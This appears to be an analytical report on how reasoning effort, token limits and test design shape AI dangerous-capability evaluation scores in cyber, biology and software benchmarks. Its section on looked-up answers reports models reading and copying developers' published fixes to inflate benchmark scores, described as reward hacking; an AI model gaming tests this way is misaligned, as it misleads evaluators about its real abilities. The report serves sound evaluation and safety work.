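On a question set such as the VCT, a model can lose points by reaching the right answer partway through its reasoning and then rejecting it. An evaluator could check for this by interrupting the reasoning at several points, asking for an answer each time, and counting how often the model switches from a right answer to a wrong one. The problem should be rare in capture-the-flag tasks, where submitting a correct flag normally ends the attempt.

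### Distraction and overthinking

The best-known evidence that longer reasoning can lower scores comes from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). Gema, Hägele and colleagues designed tasks on which they expected models to do worse with longer reasoning, a pattern called inverse scaling. They tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1.

In one task, the model must count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange along with irrelevant probabilities or Python code. The answer is always two. Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to about 85–90% with mathematical distractions and about 80% with code. When more reasoning was requested from o3, its accuracy held fairly steady on the mathematical version and rose on the code version.

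In another task, models predicted students' grades from information about their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, but as Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Adding examples of other students and their grades to the prompt largely fixed the problem, and the length of reasoning then made no clear difference for eight of the nine models.

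Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length in two ways. In "controlled" runs, they requested a certain amount of reasoning or set an effort level. In "natural" runs, they gave no instruction about length, collected five responses to each question, and compared the shorter responses with the longer ones. Some of the steepest falls in accuracy came from the natural runs. When the counting task included five mathematical distractions, R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest natural responses to 30% in its longest, but the controlled runs showed no such fall.

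Comparing a model's naturally longer and shorter responses can't establish that longer reasoning caused the errors, because a model that gets confused on one attempt is likely to write more and also to answer wrongly. On a set of logic puzzles, Opus 4 did worse in its longer natural responses, but it was one of at least three models whose overall accuracy rose when researchers requested more reasoning.

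Longer reasoning also did not lower scores on several standard arithmetic benchmarks, including one that adds irrelevant sentences to word problems. Inverse scaling was therefore far from universal, even among 2025 models.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar fall on questions about nested beliefs, such as what one character thinks another believes. o3's accuracy dropped from 83.8% at the lowest effort setting to 69.3% at the highest. On a simpler test based on conversations, effort made almost no difference.

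Truncation could explain some of this fall. Gong and colleagues capped output at 2,048 tokens for every model that allowed it. Most of R1's errors on the nested-belief test came in long responses, peaking at around 8,000 to 10,000 characters. At roughly four characters per token, that is 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, about where the cap would have cut a response off.

The same problem affects the team's evidence that moderate reasoning works best. Qwen3-8B scored 48.1% on the nested-belief test with thinking on and 55.8% with thinking off. It scored 70.6% when the software stopped its thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. That higher score may be due to the shorter reasoning, or the earlier stop may have left room for an answer.

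Training may also affect whether longer reasoning hurts performance. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that, before training on reasoning, a model's performance collapsed as it reasoned for longer about sound. After training that rewarded good reasoning and penalised overthinking, accuracy rose to a peak of 77.1% at about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. The falls that Gema and colleagues measured may therefore not occur in newer models with different training.

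Some of Evolve-CTF's rewritten cyber challenges contain useless code, so they can test the effect of distraction. Honarvar and colleagues write that their findings "do not appear to confirm" earlier results in which more reasoning hurt performance on tasks with distracting information. Gemini 3 Pro did score lower with high reasoning, but its two settings may have been the same in practice.

This was a weak test of distraction, because some of the distractions barely affected the agents. They solved 97.0% of runs with misleading comments in the code, compared with 98.0% on the original challenges. Agents can also run the code, which Gema's models could not do. A stronger test would compare the effect of high reasoning effort on challenges with and without added useless code. If distraction was the cause, high effort should lower scores more on the challenges with that code.

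The biology results show little sign of overthinking, since the OpenAI models' pass rates on GeneBench-Pro kept rising up to max effort. Irrelevant details could still mislead a model on a troubleshooting question with a long description of an experiment. An evaluator could test this by removing those details and checking whether scores still fall with longer reasoning.

### Repeated checking

A model can spend its extra effort on checks that never lead to a finished result. In an example from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, an AI agent had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a project to design 30 proteins. Each protein had to bind to GDF-8, which helps regulate muscle, but not to the nearly identical GDF-11.

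Claude Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 attempted the project twice, once at high effort and once at max. In one run it stopped trying to avoid GDF-11 and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other it delivered nothing and was silent for the last eight hours. Anthropic says the model repeatedly got stuck in loops verifying its own work. In several other cases, Opus 5 ran out of time after spending hours fixing a checking procedure it had built before it had results to check.

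The two protein-design runs can't show that higher effort caused the loops. There was only one run at each setting and none at low or medium, and Anthropic doesn't say which setting produced which outcome. The blogger thezvi thinks the effort level may have been too high. He also argues that no smart user would let an agent sit idle for eight hours during such an expensive project.

Opus 5 performed better on shorter, more clearly defined biology tasks. It scored 59% on the VCT, compared with 56% for Mythos 5. When given two hours to model and design RNA sequences, it did about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better. When both models had 24 hours and eight graded reports from another model's earlier attempts, Opus 5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on all but one measure. This fits Anthropic's view that Opus 5 struggles with long projects, but the 24-hour version also tested how well the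 models learned from the earlier reports.

Gema and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the logic puzzles. Models worked through the clues systematically in their shortest responses, but in their longest they tended to try every possible arrangement and repeatedly expressed doubt about their own deductions.

Extra checking can also prevent mistakes. LatchBio's *How Good is Opus 5 at Biology?*, a company blog post, describes a data analysis in which one type of immune cell appeared unusually common. Opus 5 regrouped the cells independently, ran a second kind of test, and rejected the finding as an error that arose because pairs of cells were measured as one. It also confirmed that a different signal was real. The model already had results to check, and the checks changed its conclusion.

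An evaluator can distinguish useful from unproductive checking by recording when an agent first completes a draft and how much its later work improves that draft. In an unproductive loop, the agent finishes the draft late or never, or keeps checking it without changing it. The evaluator could also rerun the task and tell the agent to deliver a rough version early. If the agent then succeeds, excessive checking is a more likely cause of the original failure than a lack of skill.

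### Truncation

Qwen3-8B scores low on school mathematics with thinking on and a tight cap on response length. Truncation, where the cap ends a response before the model has answered, probably explains most of this.

In agent tasks, a total token limit can end the whole attempt, as it did in nearly all the failed Evolve-CTF runs. The share of attempts that end this way can help explain a plateau, as in the attempts McFadyen and colleagues ran without feedback.

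| Benchmark | Ended after repeated answers | Ran out of tokens | Scores at the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 65.5% | 34.5% | still rising for all six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 92.1% | 7.9% | mixed |
| FrontierMath | 94.2% | 5.8% | mixed |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 98.1% | 1.9% | level for five of six models |
| HealthBench | 100.0% | 0.0% | level for all six models |

A larger token limit would probably have raised scores further on Terminal-Bench, where about a third of attempts ran out of tokens, but alone it would have changed nothing on HealthBench, where no attempt reached the existing limit. Running out of tokens in these runs didn't always mean failure, because a model without feedback could keep working after submitting a correct answer.

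Time limits can also make scores level off or fall. The Opus 5 protein-design runs were limited to 24 hours, so repeated checking and the deadline may both have contributed to the missing designs. With more time, the model might have finished, or it might have continued checking.

Evaluators should check for truncation before attributing a drop to overthinking, because both can lower scores at higher effort. If the score recovers when the affected questions are rerun with a higher token cap, the original cap was at least partly responsible. If the score barely changes, as in Dai and Fan's counting test, another explanation is more likely.

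## What the curves show about a model's capability

If a model writes a working exploit at any effort setting, it can write that exploit under those conditions, even if it fails at other settings. A failure at one setting is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded with longer reasoning, more tokens, better tools or another attempt. A test can therefore establish a lower bound on a model's ability, but not an upper bound.

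In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), researchers selected five runs in which OpenAI's Codex agent had failed to exploit a known Windows flaw, and let each continue past 300 tool calls, up to 600. One run succeeded at call 317. The other four still failed after 600 calls, which makes it more likely that the agent lacked the skill but doesn't prove it.

Sometimes a failure comes from a fault in the test. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes agents that repaired a flaw correctly but were marked as failing because they had added their own tests to a file, which conflicted with changes the scoring software later tried to make to it. Agents check their work more at higher effort, so this kind of fault could lower high-effort scores in particular, though this is an inference. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop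 for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for a pattern across similar questions rather than treating a single failed question as a diagnosis.

Repeated failures put an upper limit on a model's success rate at the setting tested. On each of 59 GeneBench-Pro problems, GPT-5.6 Sol failed all ten attempts at max effort. For any one of those problems, ten failures give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 26% on the model's success rate. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 60 failures in a row, and it would still apply only to the same setting, tools and token limit.

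### Lucky successes

Only a valid success supports the lower-bound argument, and a single success may be luck. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's capability only if the model solved it in at least two of five independent attempts. That rule suits capture-the-flag tasks, where a model is very unlikely to guess the flag, but it works badly for multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 76% chance of at least one right answer in five attempts and a 37% chance of at least two.

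Another approach is to require a minimum success rate, which *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses to separate stable ability from lucky guesses. The right threshold depends on whether the user can check each attempt. One success in twenty may be enough for an attacker who can test each exploit, but it is of little use to someone who can't tell which of twenty virology answers is right.

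### Rising, flat and falling curves

When a score rises with effort by more than noise would explain, the lower settings understated what the model could achieve on the test. Even the score at the highest setting is only a lower bound on what it could achieve.

The tasks behind a rise in the average score also matter. Suppose a model attempts ten exploits ten times each, and its average success rate goes from 50% to 60%. It may have solved the same exploits more reliably, or it may have solved one that it had always failed before. The second gain matters more to an evaluator who wants to know whether higher effort lets the model complete a new dangerous task. McFadyen and colleagues separated the two when they compared generations of models, and found that newer models solved more of the cyber tasks and solved them more consistently. Evaluators could report both measures when they compare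 effort levels.

If the model did reason more at the higher settings and no cap limited it, a flat curve shows that raising effort didn't help under the conditions of the test. Other changes, such as fresh attempts, tools or instructions, might still help. On HealthBench, more tokens added almost nothing to the score, but fresh attempts added a lot. Le and colleagues found that telling an agent how to build and test a program raised its success at stopping a known crash by about 20% in projects written in C and C++. An agent that can't build the program can't test its repair, however long it reasons. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require training, and a flat effort curve is consistent with either.

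When a model's score falls at higher effort, the tasks it solved at lower effort are still evidence of its capability. Sun and colleagues analysed published runs of DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks that each model attempted four times per effort setting. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 90 tasks at least once at high effort and 85 at xhigh. It solved 12 tasks only at high and seven only at xhigh, for a total of 97 across the two settings. An evaluator who kept only the xhigh result would miss the 12 tasks solved only at high. Some of the increase to 97 comes from having eight attempts per task instead of four, so a fair comparison would also give a single setting eight attempts.

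### Answers that models look up

A higher score doesn't always mean more skill, because a model may use its extra effort to find an existing answer. Sun and colleagues found this on 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The test environment included each software project's history, which sometimes contained the original developers' fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh.

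The team then removed the history and blocked most internet access. Sol's score fell from 77.3% to 59.1% at xhigh effort and from 61.4% to 59.1% at low effort, so the apparent benefit of higher effort disappeared.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports a similar comparison for Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual, another set of software repair tasks. Jain works at Cursor, which sells a coding tool. The table shows how much each model gained between low effort and its highest tested setting in the two environments. The first seven rows come from Sun and colleagues.

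| Model | Highest setting | Gain in the original environment | Gain with answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | xhigh | +15.9 points | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | xhigh | +15.9 | +11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | xhigh | +45.5 | +9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | xhigh | +25.0 | −6.8 |
| Inkling | max | +47.7 | +29.5 |
| Kimi K3 | max | +27.3 | +15.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | max | +25.0 | +18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | max | +11.7 | +7.7 |

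The gain from higher effort shrank for every model, but most still gained something. The individual figures from Sun and colleagues are rough, because each model attempted each task once per setting and a single task is worth 2.3 points. Sol's score of 59.1% at both settings doesn't show that effort has no effect on its ability to repair software.

Sol did not always need the answers it read. At xhigh, it read the developers' repair on 33 tasks but solved only eight fewer tasks without access. On one task, it wrote its own repair with reasoning switched off. At xhigh, it did the same work but then found the developers' version and copied that instead. The restricted environment may also have made the tasks harder in other ways. Blocking the internet removes ordinary documentation, and Sol still tried to look up answers online on 68.2% of tasks at xhigh, which used up steps.

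Cyber tests built from public vulnerabilities could have the same problem. This is an inference from the software results, since neither Sun and colleagues nor Jain measured lookups on exploit tests. A published repair shows where a flaw is and often how to trigger it, and someone may already have published an exploit. CyberGym, on which GPT-5 gained substantially from high effort, consists entirely of known flaws that developers have repaired. If an agent can reach this material and searches more at higher effort, part of its gain could come from better searching.

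On defensive tasks, Le and colleagues saw agents search for a bug report's number and retrieve the published fix word for word. They don't say whether this happened more often at higher effort.

Lookups may also be rare when the test makes them difficult. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of finding vulnerabilities in mobile apps, includes an audit of 124 successful runs. Only six runs contained the identifier of a specific public vulnerability, and in two of those the identifiers belonged to flaws the agent's exploit hadn't used. A model may still remember a vulnerability from training without naming it, so the audit can't rule out every kind of prior knowledge.

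Test designers can also make an old answer less useful. In the kernel exploit benchmark, the agent must read eight bytes from a memory address that changes on every run, so an exploit copied from the internet won't supply the answer directly. It could still help the agent find the flaw.

Whether a lookup should count depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A model that quickly finds and adapts a published exploit gives real help to someone attacking an unpatched system. The same result is poor evidence that the model could exploit a flaw nobody has discovered. Evaluators can measure both abilities by running each effort setting with and without access to outside material.

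### Comparing answers question by question

Suppose a model answers 100 questions once at each of two settings, and scores 50% at low effort and 55% at high. The gain is five points. If the evaluator treats the two scores as unrelated samples, the standard error of the gain, which measures its typical random error, is:

√(0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 100) ≈ 7.1 points

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −9 to +19 points, so the result is consistent with either a large gain or a sizeable loss.

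But the model answered the same questions both times, so the evaluator can compare the answers one question at a time. Suppose 15 answers changed from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. The other 75 didn't change. The standard error of the paired difference is then:

√((0.15 + 0.10 − 0.05²) ÷ 100) ≈ 5.0 points

Pairing narrows the interval to about −5 to +15 points because it removes the uncertainty that comes from some questions being harder than others at both settings. The interval is still too wide to show that higher effort helped. With the same pattern of changes, it would exclude zero only with more than about 380 questions, compared with about 765 without pairing. The VCT has 322 questions, so even a paired comparison with one answer per question might not detect a five-point gain. Repeating each question several times would reduce the uncertainty from variation in the model's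 answers to the same question.

Sol's drop on SWE-Bench Pro shows why it helps to compare results task by task. The 95% intervals for its two xhigh scores overlap, running from 63% to 87% in the original environment and from 44% to 72% in the restricted one. But Sol solved eight tasks only in the original environment and none only in the restricted one. If the environment made no difference, all eight changes would go the same way less than 1% of the time.

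*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains well-established methods for calculating these margins, including for groups of related questions such as Evolve-CTF's families of rewritten challenges. But published margins may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If so, a reported standard error of 5 points should be between about 8 and 12.5.

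Comparing more settings also raises the chance of finding a false difference. With five effort settings, there are ten pairs to compare. If all five settings are equally good and their errors are independent, there is more than a one in four chance that at least one pair will appear to differ at the usual 5% level. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) found this problem in a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. After correction for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer statistically significant.

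### Choosing the best of several settings

An evaluator who tries several settings and reports the highest score will usually report a number that is too high, because the option that performs best in a sample tends to owe part of its lead to luck. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) describe this general problem in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*.

Suppose a model's true score is 50% at each of five effort settings, and each measured score has an independent standard error of 5 points. The highest of the five measured scores will on average be 1.16 standard errors above the true score, so an evaluator who reports the highest score would report about 56% on average.

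When all five settings use the same questions, their scores share some error, because an easy set of questions raises all of them. If they share as much error as in the 100-question example, the bias from choosing the best setting falls to about 4 points. The questions may still be unusually easy or hard, which is a separate source of error.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds a consistent upward bias of this kind when researchers tune a model's setup and report the best result. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same problem in randomised experiments, finds that the bias is largest when samples are small and the options nearly tie, and small when one option is clearly better. GPT-5.6 Luna's GeneBench-Pro results are closer to the latter case, since its pass rate was clearly highest at max effort. Several Evolve-CTF configurations are closer to the small-sample, near-tie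 case.

The usual remedy is to choose the setting with one set of runs and measure the score at that setting with new runs. If there are few questions, the evaluator can choose the setting on half of them and report the score on the other half.

Selection bias affects average scores more than it affects the lower-bound argument. A valid solution to an exploit at medium effort needs no discount, even if the evaluator also tried four other settings. But a claim that the model solves 56% of exploits at medium effort does need correcting.

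### Testing whether a model is below a danger threshold

Some developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and require stronger safeguards once a model crosses one. To conclude that a model is below a threshold, evaluators need to test it under the strongest conditions a plausible attacker could arrange.

UK AISI illustrates the risk with a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the threshold were 20%, an evaluator who stopped at 2 million tokens would classify the model as safe, but one who continued to 50 million would not.

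The 5% score doesn't show how many of the tasks the model could solve with repeated attempts. Fifty million tokens would also cover 25 separate attempts of 2 million each. If the model has an independent 5% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would solve about 72% of the tasks at least once. If it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, it would remain at 5%. An evaluator who wants to rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold therefore needs results from repeated attempts at each task as well as the average score.

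The highest effort setting doesn't always give the best score, so an evaluator could try several settings on a small sample, then run the most promising one on new tasks with good tools, a large total token limit and several attempts. Results with the model's safeguards switched off also matter if an attacker might get around them. The case that a model hasn't reached a capability threshold is strongest when its score stays well below the threshold throughout and more effort, tokens and attempts no longer raise the score. This is still a judgement, because someone may later find a better method, which is why McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

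Evaluators only need to test as much effort as an attacker could plausibly apply. A state agency could pay for thousands of long attempts and build its own tools, while a lone criminal probably could not. McFadyen and colleagues note that results with large token limits show what well-resourced actors might achieve, while results with small limits are more informative about people with fewer resources, so evaluators should say which attacker they have in mind.

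Overestimating a model can also do harm. If a score crosses a threshold only because the model looked up answers or the chosen setting happened to give a high score, the developer may restrict a model that security staff or biologists could have used safely.

### Estimating ordinary misuse

A score from the strongest conditions can poorly predict what most users will do. To estimate ordinary misuse, an evaluator needs to test the model with the default settings and normal safeguards, at prices users would accept. The estimate should still include max effort if users can easily select it, but the evaluator should consider how many would and what it would cost them.

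Sun and colleagues provide cost figures from DeepSWE. They estimated the results if a user tried each task and, only after a failure, retried once at the same effort. The table converts their estimates into cost per success, the measure Irregular proposed for choosing token limits.

| Model | Success at low | Cost per success at low | Success at xhigh | Cost per success at xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
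| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% | $1.04 | 70.6% | $0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% | $1.75 | 72.0% | $3.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | $2.83 | 79.9% | $7.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% | $8.69 | 64.2% | $27.43 |

Low effort cost less per success for three of the four models, so a user with many tasks and little money might choose it. If a similar pattern held for cyberattacks, a test at xhigh would overstate what such a user typically achieves per attempt. An attacker with one valuable target would care more about the chance of success than about a few extra dollars.

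Luna is the exception because its success rate rose so much at xhigh that each success cost less than at low effort, even though each task cost about 15 times as much. An estimate of ordinary misuse based on low effort would be badly wrong for a model like this, because even a user who wanted to spend as little as possible per success would do better at xhigh. These are software tasks with a reliable check for success, so the prices don't transfer directly to virology or hacking. An evaluator could calculate the same figures for a dangerous-capability test by recording the cost of every attempt at each effort setting.
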